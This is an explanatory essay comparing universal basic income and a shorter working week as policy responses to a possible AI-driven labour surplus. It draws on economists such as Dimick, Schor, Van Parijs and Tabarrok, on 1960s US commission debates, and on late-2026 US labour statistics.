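# Universal basic income and the shorter working week as responses to automation

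## What a labour surplus is and what the two policies would do about it

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual, with no means test (a check on income or wealth) and no requirement to work. A shorter working week is a cut in the hours that count as a full-time job. Some people support a basic income to end poverty, or a shorter week to give workers more free time, but both are also proposed as responses to automation. Machines, and lately artificial intelligence (AI), do work that employers used to pay people for. If that goes far enough, there may be a labour surplus, meaning that employers want fewer hours of human work than people want to sell. A basic income would then support people whether or not they had a job, while a shorter week would spread the remaining work over more people.

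Both policies address a labour surplus, a lasting state in which people offer more hours of work than employers will buy at going wages. A recession does not count, because demand for workers later recovers. The decline of a single trade does not count either if the people who leave it find work elsewhere at similar pay.

### Counting hours

The arithmetic starts from an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

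total hours worked = number of workers × hours per worker

In *AI, Unemployment and Work*, an April 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the George Mason University economist Alex Tabarrok asked readers to imagine first that AI would bring 40% unemployment, and then that it would bring a three-day week. If 100 people each work 40 hours a week and only 60 of them keep their jobs, those 60 work 2,400 hours in total. If all 100 instead work three eight-hour days, the total is also 2,400. Tabarrok called the first outcome a catastrophe and the second a wonderland, but wrote that, to a first approximation, they differ only in distribution.

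That approximation leaves out a good deal, starting with pay. In the first case, 60 people earn a full wage and 40 earn nothing. In the second, if the hourly wage is unchanged, everyone's weekly pay falls by 40%. To keep weekly pay the same, the hourly wage would have to rise by two-thirds, and employers might then no longer want 2,400 hours of work.

The example also treats workers as interchangeable. Suppose the 60 are nurses and the 40 are paralegals. Cutting the nurses to three days leaves the hospital short of nurses and doesn't help the paralegals until some of them retrain as nurses. Tabarrok grants that AI might make some people unemployable, but thinks it is more likely to make many people more productive, including those with fewer skills.

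### What each policy changes

A basic income changes the link between hours and income. It leaves both terms of the identity unchanged, at least until people change their behaviour in response. In Tabarrok's first case, the 40 people without work and the 60 with jobs would all receive a payment, though those with jobs would return some or all of it through taxes.

Working-time reduction cuts standard full-time hours by law, collective agreement or employer decision. Economists call it work-sharing when the purpose is to spread a given amount of work over more people. If employers want 3,200 hours of work a week from a population of 100, there are 80 jobs at 40 hours each, or 100 jobs at 32 hours.

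The 32-hour week is usually proposed at full pay, meaning the weekly wage stays the same. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 on those terms raises the hourly wage by 25%. An employer with 80 staff would pay the same wage bill for a fifth fewer hours, and hiring the 20 people needed to replace those hours would raise the bill by a quarter. Higher output per hour could offset some or all of the added cost.

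People often use "four-day week" to mean either a shorter working week or a compressed one, which fits the same hours into fewer days. Somebody who works four ten-hour days still works 40 hours, so a compressed week frees no work for anyone else.

### How automation removes work, and how work comes back

A new machine lets a firm make the same output with fewer hours of labour. Employment in the industry can still rise if sales grow faster than output per worker, but it falls if they grow more slowly. This rule comes from *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), a report by the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to President Lyndon Johnson and Congress. Its introduction gives US coal mining as a painful case, where employment fell 46% in the seven years to 1954.

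Work lost to automation comes back in several ways. Lower costs can lead to lower prices, so customers buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else. Sometimes the firm itself finds more to do. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Michael Manos, chief technology officer of the data company Dun & Bradstreet, described AI cutting eight hours of work to two, after which the company could get "20 hours of work" done. New tasks also appear that nobody had time for before. An early 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib gives the example of the washing machine, which cut the labour in a load of laundry to perhaps 20 minutes and freed many women to take paid jobs.

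For a whole economy, the commission extended the hours identity by adding output. Output equals workers times hours per worker times output per hour. In growth rates, this means that unemployment holds steady only if

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − rate at which hours per worker fall

The commission expected output per hour to rise by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while annual working hours had been falling by 0.3% to 0.4% a year. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to stop unemployment rising, but the US economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long. In theory, each extra percentage point fall in hours would have lowered the required growth rate by one point.

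The qualification "on paper" is needed to avoid what economists call the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that the amount of work in an economy is fixed whatever happens to wages, hours and demand. People commit it when they reason that a machine that does a thousand hours of work must leave a thousand fewer for people, or that a cut from 40 hours to 32 must create 25 new jobs for every 100 existing ones. The identity is true, but it is a mistake to hold total hours fixed while changing hours per worker. The commission rightly warned of its own arithmetic that "a change in any of them might have caused changes in others."

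The opposite mistake, which gets less attention, is to assume that new work will always replace the old. The amount of work can grow, but nothing guarantees that it will grow enough, soon enough, or in jobs that displaced workers can do.

### The US labour market in late 2026

By the usual measures, the United States did not have a general labour surplus at the end of 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (Sellers, 2026), in the trade publication HRD America. A broader rate, which also counts people who have given up looking and part-timers who could not get full-time work, was 7.5%, the lowest in almost two years. Employers had 7.7 million vacancies in October, and the openings rate reached 4.6%. It had not been higher since May 2024. Much of that increase came in finance and professional services, fields that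 look especially open to replacement by AI, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026).

Companies attribute comparatively few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg 2026) in Fortune. That averages about 5,000 a month. By Tabarrok's figures, about 4.8 million jobs disappear across the economy in a typical month and slightly more appear. The trend is also hard to read, since employers cited AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

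Goldman's economists counted only cuts that a company had announced and attributed to AI, so the count missed hiring freezes and teams that shrank as people left. The bank's model put the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June. The bank also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 above trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

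The better evidence of trouble is in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report in which researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap of about 4.5%. The gap came from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs. But the pre-pandemic trend is an unreliable baseline, and the researchers themselves caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. While white-collar employment fell by about 700,000 after April 2023, the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, which looks more like work moving to other parts of the economy than an overall shortage of work.

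The low unemployment rate is also an imperfect measure, because people who stop looking for a job no longer count as unemployed. Rainey (2026) notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by 1 million over the year. Carl Weinberg, chief economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, takes this as a sign that workers are scarce, since most people who want a job already have one. Pay does not fit that reading very well, because hourly earnings rose 3% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%, and employers desperate for staff would normally have to offer more. The average spell of unemployment also lengthened to 27.4 weeks, the longest since December 2021. With few layoffs and little hiring, the market is hard on anyone looking for a job, but it is some way short of an economy-wide labour surplus.

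### The case that no lasting surplus is coming

Many economists think the labour surplus will never arrive. Their most fundamental argument, made in the Econlib essay, is that people work because time and resources are limited, and automation has never removed those limits. It frees time and money, which people then spend on wants they could not meet before. The British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that automation would allow a three-hour working day, but full-time workers in the United States still averaged 42 hours a week in 2024.

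Slow adoption and demography strengthen the case. Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Tabarrok's at George Mason, expects AI to change most jobs without causing mass unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports his reasoning that government, universities, health care and non-profits make up 40% to 50% of the US economy and will adapt very slowly, so AI might lift annual growth from 2% to 2.5%. At that pace, workers would have time to change jobs. The market strategist Tom Lee argues that the US has had a labour shortage since 2018 and that it will last until about 2035, in which case automation would mostly make up for missing workers. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy McKinsey likewise find, in *Workforce in motion*, that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces.

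If all this is right, the United States needs neither policy to cure a labour surplus, and each would have to be justified on other grounds. Tabarrok still favours more holidays because he thinks leisure is good. The pressing need would be to help workers change jobs. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that roughly 11 million workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupations, and that only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining.

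The argument is weakest in its step from new wants to new jobs. Endless wants ensure demand for goods and services, but they ensure demand for human work only where people remain better or cheaper than machines at supplying some of those goods and services. When washing machines took over the laundry, plenty of other work remained that no machine could do. The Econlib essay admits that nobody knows what the next jobs will be. Cowen's forecast rests largely on the slowness of institutions, which could delay a surplus without preventing one. The historical record is good evidence about machines that take over some tasks, but much weaker evidence about machines that could take over nearly all of them.

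### The same choice in the 1950s and 1960s

American unions argued over a version of this choice in 1953, as the Korean War wound down and layoffs spread. Local branches of the United Auto Workers wanted "30 for 40", a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Their president, Walter Reuther, preferred a guaranteed annual wage for laid-off workers. Reuther prevailed (Bush 2017, *Basic Income or a reduced work week?*), and in 1955 Ford and General Motors agreed to pay their most senior workers roughly 60% of wages for 26 weeks after a layoff. This was far from a basic income, since it covered only people who had lost a job at a particular firm.

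By the early 1960s the main union federation, the AFL-CIO, was asking for a 35-hour week. In 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the car worker James Boggs, sent President Johnson a memorandum asking instead for an adequate income for every individual and family "as a matter of right". The committee argued that "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, was breaking the link between jobs and incomes. For the transition it proposed public works, cheap housing and the training of 100,000 extra teachers a year, but no cut in the working week.

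Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress that August, with Reuther among its members. The commission rejected the Triple Revolution committee's diagnosis. It argued that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and that unemployment had stayed high because demand had grown too slowly. The fall in unemployment supported that view. According to Conversable Economist (2014), the rate fell from about 5.0% in August 1964 to 3.8% in February 1966, when the commission's report came out. The commission credited tax cuts and other fiscal policy. But spending on the Vietnam War was also rising, which makes the fall harder to interpret as evidence against the committee, because the committee had argued that military budgets were propping up employment.

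The two camps were closer to agreeing that growth alone would not reach everyone. Ben Seligman, a union research director who had signed the memorandum, complained in *Automation and the State*, published in Commentary, that output had grown by as much as 6% a year without producing jobs for the displaced, the young and the unskilled. The commission recommended that government act as employer of last resort, beginning with $2 billion for about 500,000 public jobs. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an adviser to three Democratic presidents, made a similar case in 2026, calling for revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services in preference to cash payments.

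The commission also wanted a floor under family incomes, and asked Congress to study a negative income tax. This tax pays people whose income falls below a set level and gradually reduces the payment as they earn more. Unlike a basic income, it depends on what a person earns. The commission was thinking mainly of households without a breadwinner and people too old or ill to work, and said its concern here was "not fear of technological change".

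It made no recommendation on working hours, although Johnson had specifically asked for its views on the proper length of the working day, week, year and lifetime. After many hours of research and debate, the members reported that they could not agree and had unanimously decided that there was no point in documenting their differences.

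## The case for shorter hours over basic income

The fullest direct comparison of the two policies is Matthew Dimick's *Better Than Basic Income?* (2017). Dimick, a law professor at the University at Buffalo, argues that a legal limit on working hours does at least as well as a basic income on nearly all the virtues that basic income's supporters claim. He doesn't reject basic income, and he thinks a country could in principle have both. But he thinks political capital is scarce, so governments may have to choose. Every developed country already regulates hours in some way, so a shorter week would extend existing law. A basic income would be expensive and would fit badly with welfare systems that expect people to work.

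Dimick mostly uses "a limit on hours" to mean a lower overtime threshold, the number of weekly hours after which an employer must pay a higher hourly rate. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, US employers owe time and a half after 40 hours, though many salaried managers and professionals are exempt. Dimick works from proposals that the sociologist Juliet Schor made in the 1990s and drafts no reform of his own. Schor wanted a 32-hour standard week, time off in place of overtime pay, and a law that covered far more salaried staff. She also wanted a higher minimum wage so that low-paid workers would not lose income when their hours fell.

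### Freedom and free time

The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, perhaps the best-known academic supporter of basic income, defends it as a way to increase freedom. He argues that justice means giving the people with the least real freedom as much of it as possible, and that real freedom includes the means to live as one chooses. His example is a surfer who would rather surf all day than hold a job. A payment that covers food and rent makes that life possible. It also lets people who do want jobs turn down bad offers and hold out for better ones.

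Dimick accepts this but thinks it would reach few people. To keep enough people working and paying tax, a government would have to set the payment at subsistence level or below, so it would mainly affect those who earn little more than that. In his example of a $6,000 basic income alongside a flat tax of one-third, anyone who earns more than $18,000 a year pays more in tax than they receive. An accountant on $60,000 would pay $20,000 and get $6,000 back, which would bring her no closer to a four-day week. A lower overtime threshold might bring her closer to one if the law covered salaried staff like her.

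He is right about the ordinary working week. But over a whole career, the accountant gets more from the basic income than his example suggests, because she could fall back on it if she quit to retrain or look after a parent. A shorter week gives no time or money to people without a job.

Dimick also concedes that a basic income might improve the workplace more than hours rules alone, since workers could use their stronger bargaining position to change anything about the job. He replies that hours rules could be combined with other labour laws to do more still. That may be true, but he is then comparing a basic income on its own with several policies together.

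### Equality and stigma

Dimick thinks his case is strongest on equality. He grants that a large enough basic income could end poverty, but his objection, which he takes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is about how citizens regard one another. Anderson attacked theories of justice that compensate people for bad luck, including the bad luck of having talents nobody will pay for. In her parody, the state writes to "the stupid and untalented" to explain that their more productive neighbours will share what superior abilities have earned. She also objected that an equal payment treats a surfer the same as someone who stays at home to care for a relative, although the carer has another person to support.

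Dimick doubts supporters' claim that basic income avoids this insult because everyone gets it. Anyone who knows the tax schedule and the size of the payment can work out who gains and who pays, so the public would still see one group supporting another. Public schools also redistribute a great deal, but less visibly, because rich and poor families use the same service. Shorter hours come with a job, so he expects workers to see them as earned. He bases this argument on social norms about work, without evidence from people who have received a basic income.

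Dimick also expects shorter hours to narrow the income gap. Employers would hire more people to make up the lost hours, some of the new jobs would be middle-class ones, and low-paid workers would move up into them. Employers would then have to raise wages to fill the jobs those workers had left. Every later step depends on the extra hiring, and Dimick acknowledges in his footnotes that the evidence is mixed on whether shorter hours create jobs.

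Pay is another difficulty. Schor herself warned that the poorest third of workers might keep working as many hours as before, or more, because they could not afford to work less. The free time would then go mainly to the middle class. This is why Dimick insists on little or no loss of pay, so his egalitarian case depends on the minimum wage almost as much as on the hours law.

The effect on women is uncertain for a similar reason. If men used their free time to do more at home, women could compete for jobs on better terms. But if mostly women took up the shorter schedules, the old division of labour would continue. Dimick therefore wants part of the reduction in hours to come as parental leave, some of it mandatory for fathers.

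### Efficiency

A basic income could make an economy more efficient because it would be simpler to run than a collection of benefits with separate rules, and it would remove the means test, which discourages work. A claimant who loses 60 cents of benefit for every extra dollar she earns is in much the same position as someone paying a 60% tax. With a basic income she would keep the whole payment, though she would still owe ordinary tax on her wages.

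Dimick counters that people with more money tend to take more leisure, which economists call the income effect. He accuses supporters of inconsistency because they say that people will respond strongly to the end of means tests but hardly at all to free money. The accusation is weaker than it looks, since the same person can respond strongly to one and weakly to the other. His other objection is harder to answer. A large payment gives people more freedom but also more reason to stop working, while a small one has little effect on either.

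A limit on hours is harder to justify in economic theory. In a perfectly competitive labour market, workers who wanted 32-hour jobs would find employers willing to offer them at a suitable wage, so a legal limit could only interfere. Dimick's case therefore depends on a market failure. He thinks employers have enough bargaining power to set hours longer than their staff would like, because changing jobs is slow and costly and the alternatives may be no better. As a first sign of this, he points out that US hours stopped falling even as productivity rose. This is weak evidence, since workers may have preferred higher income to shorter hours.

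He writes that if employers do set hours too long, a law that shortens them will "unambiguously increase efficiency." This overstates the case, because a law can also cut hours too far. *Jornada de trabalho, produtividade e informalidade* (2026) models a cut in Brazil's 44-hour limit. In the model, a 40-hour limit leaves workers better off by the equivalent of about 0.2% of consumption, mostly because it removes hours in which they are tired and produce little. A 36-hour limit leaves them worse off by between 1.7% and 3.4%, depending on what the model assumes about output per hour. The model shows how a deeper cut can turn a gain into a loss, but it cannot identify the best length for a week, because it holds employment fixed and ignores health and work in the home.

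### Why people may work longer than they want

Workers may also push up one another's hours. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor described how this happens in large law firms in *Rat Race Redux* (1996). Partners share the firm's income, so they want to promote junior lawyers who are inclined to work very hard. They can't observe that inclination directly, so they judge it by billable hours. Junior lawyers then work long hours to show that they are hard-working, and they all end up working more than is efficient. Data from two large firms supported this account.

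An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Ana and Ben are associates who can each work 40 or 50 hours a week. A promotion worth 20 points goes to whoever works longer. If they work the same hours, each has an even chance of promotion, worth 10 points. Working the extra ten hours means losing free time worth 6 points more than any extra pay.

| | Ben works 40 hours | Ben works 50 hours |
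|---|---|---|
| Ana works 40 hours | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 0, Ben 14 |
| Ana works 50 hours | Ana 14, Ben 0 | Ana 4, Ben 4 |

Suppose Ana and Ben are competing for promotion, each can work 40 or 50 hours a week, and points measure how good each outcome is for them. If Ben works 40 hours, Ana gets 14 points by working 50 and only 10 by working 40. If Ben works 50, she gets 4 points by working 50 and none by working 40. So she works 50 hours whatever he does, and he reasons the same way. They end up with 4 points each, when they could have had 10 each by both working 40, with the same chances of promotion. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that held both of them to 40 hours would solve it.

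But the table leaves out the firm, which loses 20 hours of work a week under the rule. If those hours were worth more to the firm and its clients, beyond the associates' pay, than the 12 points the two associates gain between them, the rule would help Ana and Ben but would not be efficient.

Dimick's version of the race is about spending. He borrows an example from the economist Robert Frank, in which people choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where everyone else has 2,000. Most choose the smaller house. If people care that much about their relative position, they will all work longer to keep up with their neighbours, so nobody will move up. The economists Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park found that work hours in ten countries between 1963 and 1998 were longer where inequality was greater. This fits the theory, although the association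 could have other causes.

It is hard to say how many workers are caught in such a race. Kovvali and Masur (2025), in *Labor, Leisure, and Law*, also argue that colleagues must match one another's hours to compete for promotion, and that many occupations offer only full-time work. But they claim only that a meaningful number of Americans work too much, not that the average American does. Their argument supports a wider choice of hours better than it supports a new standard week, since a standard 32-hour week would also set the same hours for everyone.

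A lower overtime threshold would also miss lawyers, the group for whom the evidence is best, because they are among the exempt professionals. Schor's reforms might not cover them either, because she would have let employers exempt roughly the top 20% of the workforce from the standard week, provided they set an alternative standard below 60 hours.

### People who want to work more

One objection to limiting hours is that it forces free time on people who would rather have the money, whereas basic income lets recipients work as much as they like. Dimick's main answer is that US law sets no maximum, so an employee can work any number of hours as long as the employer pays the overtime premium. With an overtime threshold of 32 hours, somebody on $20 an hour could still work 40, and would earn $880 a week instead of $800.

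However, employers decide whether to offer overtime. The overtime premium is meant to make long hours expensive enough that hiring another person is cheaper, so the better it works, the fewer people will get the overtime they want.

Schor's alternative, which Dimick also presents as a way to respect individual preferences, is stricter. It replaces overtime pay with an hour and a half off for each extra hour worked. An employee who worked eight extra hours one week would get twelve hours off later, and so would work less over the year than a colleague who never stayed late. That might suit someone saving up time off for a long holiday, but someone who needed more money would have to find a second job.

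Dimick also answers that the wish to work long hours partly reflects the race itself. If everyone's hours fell, the pressure to keep up would fall too, and many people would no longer want the extra work. He thinks this justifies a cut for all workers, even though tastes differ. But this is hard to reconcile with his first answer. A limit has to be easy to exceed to accommodate people who want to work more, but such a limit won't stop the race, because Ana will go on working 50 hours for as long as the firm lets her.

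The reply also does little for people who want longer hours to pay the rent, and they may be numerous. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2023) estimated that actual hours differ from workers' ideal hours by about 15% on average. They found that workers on average wanted more hours than they had, and that low-wage workers faced the tightest constraints. Dimick's argument would instead suggest that most people work too long. The study is evidence that employers offer the wrong hours, but it gives only limited support to a general cut. For many low-paid workers, a shorter week would help only if hourly pay rose with it.

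### Spreading the work that automation leaves

Dimick suspects that technological unemployment may never arrive, since productivity was growing slowly when he wrote. If it does, he argues, the government can lower the limit on working hours as machines take over more work. Henning Meyer also favoured shorter hours over basic income. In Social Europe's *No Need For Basic Income* (2017), he wanted governments facing large-scale job losses to share out the remaining work first, and then to offer a job guarantee, meaning publicly funded work for anyone who wants it. He pointed out that supporters of basic income often tell people to top it up with a few days' work, which they cannot do if the jobs have gone.

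Schor (2025) told a US Senate committee that economists often cite the Industrial Revolution as proof that machines do not cause lasting unemployment, but overlook the fall in working hours that accompanied it. People in high-income countries worked about 3,000 hours a year in 1870 and about 2,000 a century later. By her reckoning, this meant that a third fewer jobs had to be replaced. If 100 people go from 3,000 hours a year to 2,000, their total falls from 300,000 to 200,000. Machines could therefore have taken over a third of the work without anyone losing a job.

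Output grew enormously over that century, so this illustrates scale and is not an estimate of how many jobs shorter hours saved. It does show that the economy adjusted to machines through both new work and shorter hours, though optimists usually mention only the new work.

The United States nearly adopted a 30-hour week during the Depression. The main union federation wanted it as a response to unemployment, and in 1933 the Senate passed a bill from Hugo Black to require it. President Roosevelt supported the idea at first, then backed away under pressure from business. The law passed in 1938 set a threshold for overtime pay but did not cap hours, and it had no provision for lowering the threshold as productivity rose.

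Schor calculates that between 1973 and 2019 the United States used less than 8% of its productivity growth to reduce hours. Britain used 13%, while Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands used between 25% and 38%. Policy seems to account for much of the difference. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites research that attributes most of the gap in hours between the United States and Europe to labour regulation. European unions promoted this regulation with the slogan "work less, work all."

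She fears that if AI raises productivity and the working week stays the same, layoffs will multiply. Her own figures give some reason to doubt this, because the United States took almost none of its productivity gains as shorter hours for half a century and still had low unemployment in late 2026. New demand was enough to keep people in work. Her argument therefore depends on AI removing work faster than earlier technology did, and she acknowledged to the senators that nobody yet knows whether it will.

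The economist Dean Baker also expects no great loss of jobs, but thinks a large one would be easy to deal with. In *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, Baker (2026) responded to Bill Gates's prediction in an interview that AI would take people's jobs, writing that such predictions treat working hours as fixed. Americans work about 1,800 hours a year, against 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. If 150 million Americans work 1,800 hours each, the total is 270 billion hours. If AI made it possible to produce the same output in 180 billion hours, all 150 million could keep their jobs at 1,200 hours a year, which would allow a 30-hour week with 12 weeks of paid holiday.

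Baker mistakenly says this would take a one-third rise in productivity, when the figure should be one-half. A rise of one-third would bring the total to 202.5 billion hours, or 1,350 per worker, roughly what Germans already work. The corrected figure supports his point rather well, because a rise in productivity larger than almost any economist predicts would give Americans the working year of a rich country that exists today.

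As with any cut in hours at full pay, though, the hourly wage would have to rise, here as fast as productivity, and employers will not necessarily agree to that. According to Baker (2026), in *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom*, productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973 and most people's living standards rose with it, above all because of unions. Roughly a third of private-sector workers belonged to a union in the 1950s. By 2017, according to Dimick, the share was about 6%.

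Some economists also dispute that spreading work evenly is efficient. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* analyses a future in which machines drive down the value of human labour, and finds it best to phase out work gradually, starting with the people who are least productive and enjoy their jobs least. Suppose one worker produces $100 an hour and another $20. Cutting eight hours a week from each reduces output by $960, while cutting all sixteen from the second reduces it by $320. The people who stop work then need an income, which a basic income could provide.

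Dimick thinks the worst outcome would be a society divided into those who work and those who live on what the workers pay. The two sides disagree about whether a job is worth having apart from what it produces. If work is mainly a burden, it makes sense to release the least productive workers first, but if it also gives people a place in society, sharing it may be worth the lost output.

### Where the gains from automation would go

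Many supporters of basic income assume that automation will pay for it, because machines will do most of the work and their owners' profits can support everyone else. Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, doubts that it would happen this way. In Nieswandt's example, 100 people in a shoe factory work eight-hour shifts and make 2,000 pairs a day. New robots then halve the time each pair takes. The owner could keep all 100 people on full pay for four-hour shifts, lay off half of them, or keep everyone on full shifts and make 4,000 pairs. The last option is the most profitable as long as the extra shoes sell, so automation leads to more shoes.

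The extra profit lasts only until competitors buy the same robots. The price of shoes then falls, and customers get the benefit. Any remaining profit belongs to the owners unless the state taxes it or takes a share in the business, and Nieswandt argues that a high degree of automation doesn't change this. The plan is also somewhat circular. If the owners hold all the wealth, they must fund the payments their former workers use to buy shoes from them, which amounts to giving the shoes away.

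That shows that a basic income would still need ordinary taxation, not that there would be nothing to tax. Cheaper shoes make the country as a whole richer, even if the shoe company gains nothing.

Nieswandt is more favourable to shorter hours, but thinks only the law can bring them about. Even a worker-owned factory could not move to a four-hour day at full pay, because its labour would cost twice as much per pair as its rivals' and it would go out of business. Firms are in the same position as Ana and Ben. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes a similar problem in a model with many firms. Under certain conditions, every firm expands output, although all the firms and their workers would do better if everyone held back.

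The model's comparison leaves out customers, who pay higher prices when firms act like a cartel and agree to produce less. A national law also can't bind shoe factories in other countries, so the argument works best for services that face little foreign competition.

If Nieswandt is right that owners will respond to robots by producing more, the reason to shorten hours is leisure, as it is for Tabarrok, rather than saving jobs. But she concedes that owners would lay off workers once they could sell no more shoes. She also relied on a view common among AI researchers in 2019, that AI would remain limited to narrow and repetitive tasks, and AI has since gone well beyond them.

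Dimick also argues that choosing time over products would benefit the environment. He cites a study of 27 high-income countries from 1970 to 2007, which found strong evidence that shorter hours reduce environmental pressure by keeping the economy smaller. It found weaker evidence that people with more time also consume in less damaging ways, for example by choosing slower transport. But most of the environmental benefit comes from producing less, so it shrinks to the extent that output holds up, as many supporters of the 32-hour week promise it will.

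## The case for basic income, and the objection that shorter hours are not universal

The main objection to shorter hours is that they are not universal, because every benefit in Dimick's case for them reaches people through a job. A cut from 40 hours to 32 at full pay gives free time and a protected weekly wage only to people with full-time jobs. Everyone else benefits only indirectly, for example if an employer hires to make up the lost hours.

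Dimick concedes that shorter hours are "only available to those who work" but counts this in their favour, because he expects voters to respect a benefit that people have earned. He still calls hours regulation the more universal policy because he is comparing who would get more free time, and basic income does little for the middle class in that respect. The objection is about who would receive any benefit at all.

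A shorter working week leaves out several different groups. Unemployed people have no hours to cut. An unpaid carer may work 60 hours a week but has no employer the law could hold to a limit. Some disabled people can't take even a part-time job, and most students don't work full-time. A self-employed plumber is paid by the job, and a driver who finds passengers through an app is paid by the trip, so neither has a weekly wage for the law to protect.

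Part-time employees are a less obvious case, because whether they gain or fall behind depends on how the rule treats hourly pay. Suppose a full-time worker on $20 an hour goes from 40 hours to 32 and keeps her $800 a week, which raises her rate to $25 an hour. Her colleague does the same job for 24 hours a week and earns $480. If the colleague's rate stays at $20, she is now paid a fifth less per hour for identical work. If the employer has to raise everyone's hourly rate, her pay rises to $600 a week, but she gets no extra free time.

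### How many adults it would miss

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) estimated the US population aged 16 and over at 275.4 million in August, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. Of these, 162.7 million had work, 7.0 million were unemployed, and 105.6 million were outside the labour force, meaning they neither had a job nor were looking for one.

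A self-employed person who works 20 hours a week could be counted twice, because they belong to two of the groups that a shorter week would miss. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *People at work in nonagricultural industries by class of worker* (2026) avoids this problem by listing the self-employed separately from employees. It also shows that 39.8 million people worked fewer than 35 hours in the October survey week. At least 13 million of them don't count as part-timers, because they usually work full time and had a short week for reasons such as illness or a holiday.

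| Group | People in every 100 adults |
|---|---|
| Employees who usually work full time | 46 |
| Employees who usually work part time | 8 |
| Self-employed | 3 |
| Farm workers, and people away from work in the survey week | 2 |
| Unemployed | 3 |
| Outside the labour force | 38 |

A 32-hour week would therefore directly reach 46 to 48 of every 100 adults. A US law would probably reach fewer, since many salaried employees are exempt from overtime rules.

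These figures are approximate because they combine August and October data and divide people on short hours for economic reasons using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 split, in which about 65% usually worked part time. "Part time" means under 35 hours, so a few people in the second row would gain an hour or two. The self-employed row excludes owners of incorporated businesses, whom the bureau counts as employees. Platform workers have no separate row, but people whose main job is driving or delivering through an app should mostly appear among the self-employed.

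The figure of 52 also overstates the number of people in difficulty. The 38 outside the labour force include students, carers, people too ill to work, and retired people, many of whom already have a public pension and have no use for a shorter week. Only about 2 of the 38 said in the survey that they wanted a job.

But a labour surplus would make the objection stronger. Someone who loses a full-time job moves from the first row of the table to one of the last two, so a shorter week protects fewer people the longer a government waits to introduce it. A basic income reaches the same number of people whatever happens to employment.

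### Basic income as a way to share jobs

Supporters of basic income also see it as a way to share work. Van Parijs (2018), in *Basic Income and the Left*, a collection of essays from a European debate, calls it a "flexible, intelligent form of job sharing." People who work too much could afford to cut their hours or take a break. People without jobs could then take over those hours, even for only a day or two a week, because they would keep the basic income on top of their wages.

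Dimick's illustrative scheme combines a $6,000 basic income with a flat tax of one-third. Under this scheme, a shop assistant who earns $18,000 a year for a five-day week pays $6,000 in tax and gets $6,000 back, so her income is unchanged. If she drops to four days, her wages fall by $3,600 but her tax falls by $1,200, so the day off costs her only $2,400 a year.

An unemployed neighbour takes over that day. He earns $3,600, keeps $2,400 after tax, and still has his $6,000 basic income. If he had instead been on a means-tested benefit of $6,000 that fell by a dollar for every dollar he earned, he would have finished the year with $6,000 whether he took the work or not.

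The mechanism is weaker for higher earners. For an accountant on $60,000, the tax reduces the cost of taking a day off each week from $12,000 a year to $8,000. But the scheme also leaves her $14,000 a year worse off before she changes her hours, and people with less money tend to work more, so she might work either less or more. Most job sharing would probably be in low-paid work, and employers would still have to agree to split the jobs.

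Van Parijs considers working time over a whole career as well as within a single week. He argues that with a secure basic income, people could move more easily between employment, training and family, so fewer would burn out or retire early. He agrees that a job matters for reasons other than pay, and thinks this is why most people would keep working even with a generous basic income.

The big advantage of this kind of job sharing is that nobody has to work less than they want to. But nobody can say in advance how many hours it would free, or whether unemployed people could do the work. It also wouldn't help Ana and Ben, the two associates competing for promotion, since either would still hurt their chances by going home first.

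### Income as an inheritance

Van Parijs also argues for a basic income on the basis of what people are owed. Unlike the job-sharing argument, which is about a basic income's effects, this argument would hold even if nobody's hours changed.

In *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) argue that most of the income earned in rich countries is a gift. An electrician today earns far more than an equally skilled and hard-working electrician did a century ago. Neither invented the machines, the science or the legal system that account for most of the difference. If the present generation inherited these things, its workers can't claim everything produced with them. The inheritance belongs equally to all, including people without jobs.

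Jobs are unequally shared. Employers often pay more than they need to fill a post, for instance to keep experienced staff or to discourage slacking. Economists call these efficiency wages. They shut out some people who would gladly do the same work for less, so part of the wage is a reward for having got the job. Van Parijs and Vanderborght would tax these gains and pay everyone the highest basic income the economy could sustain.

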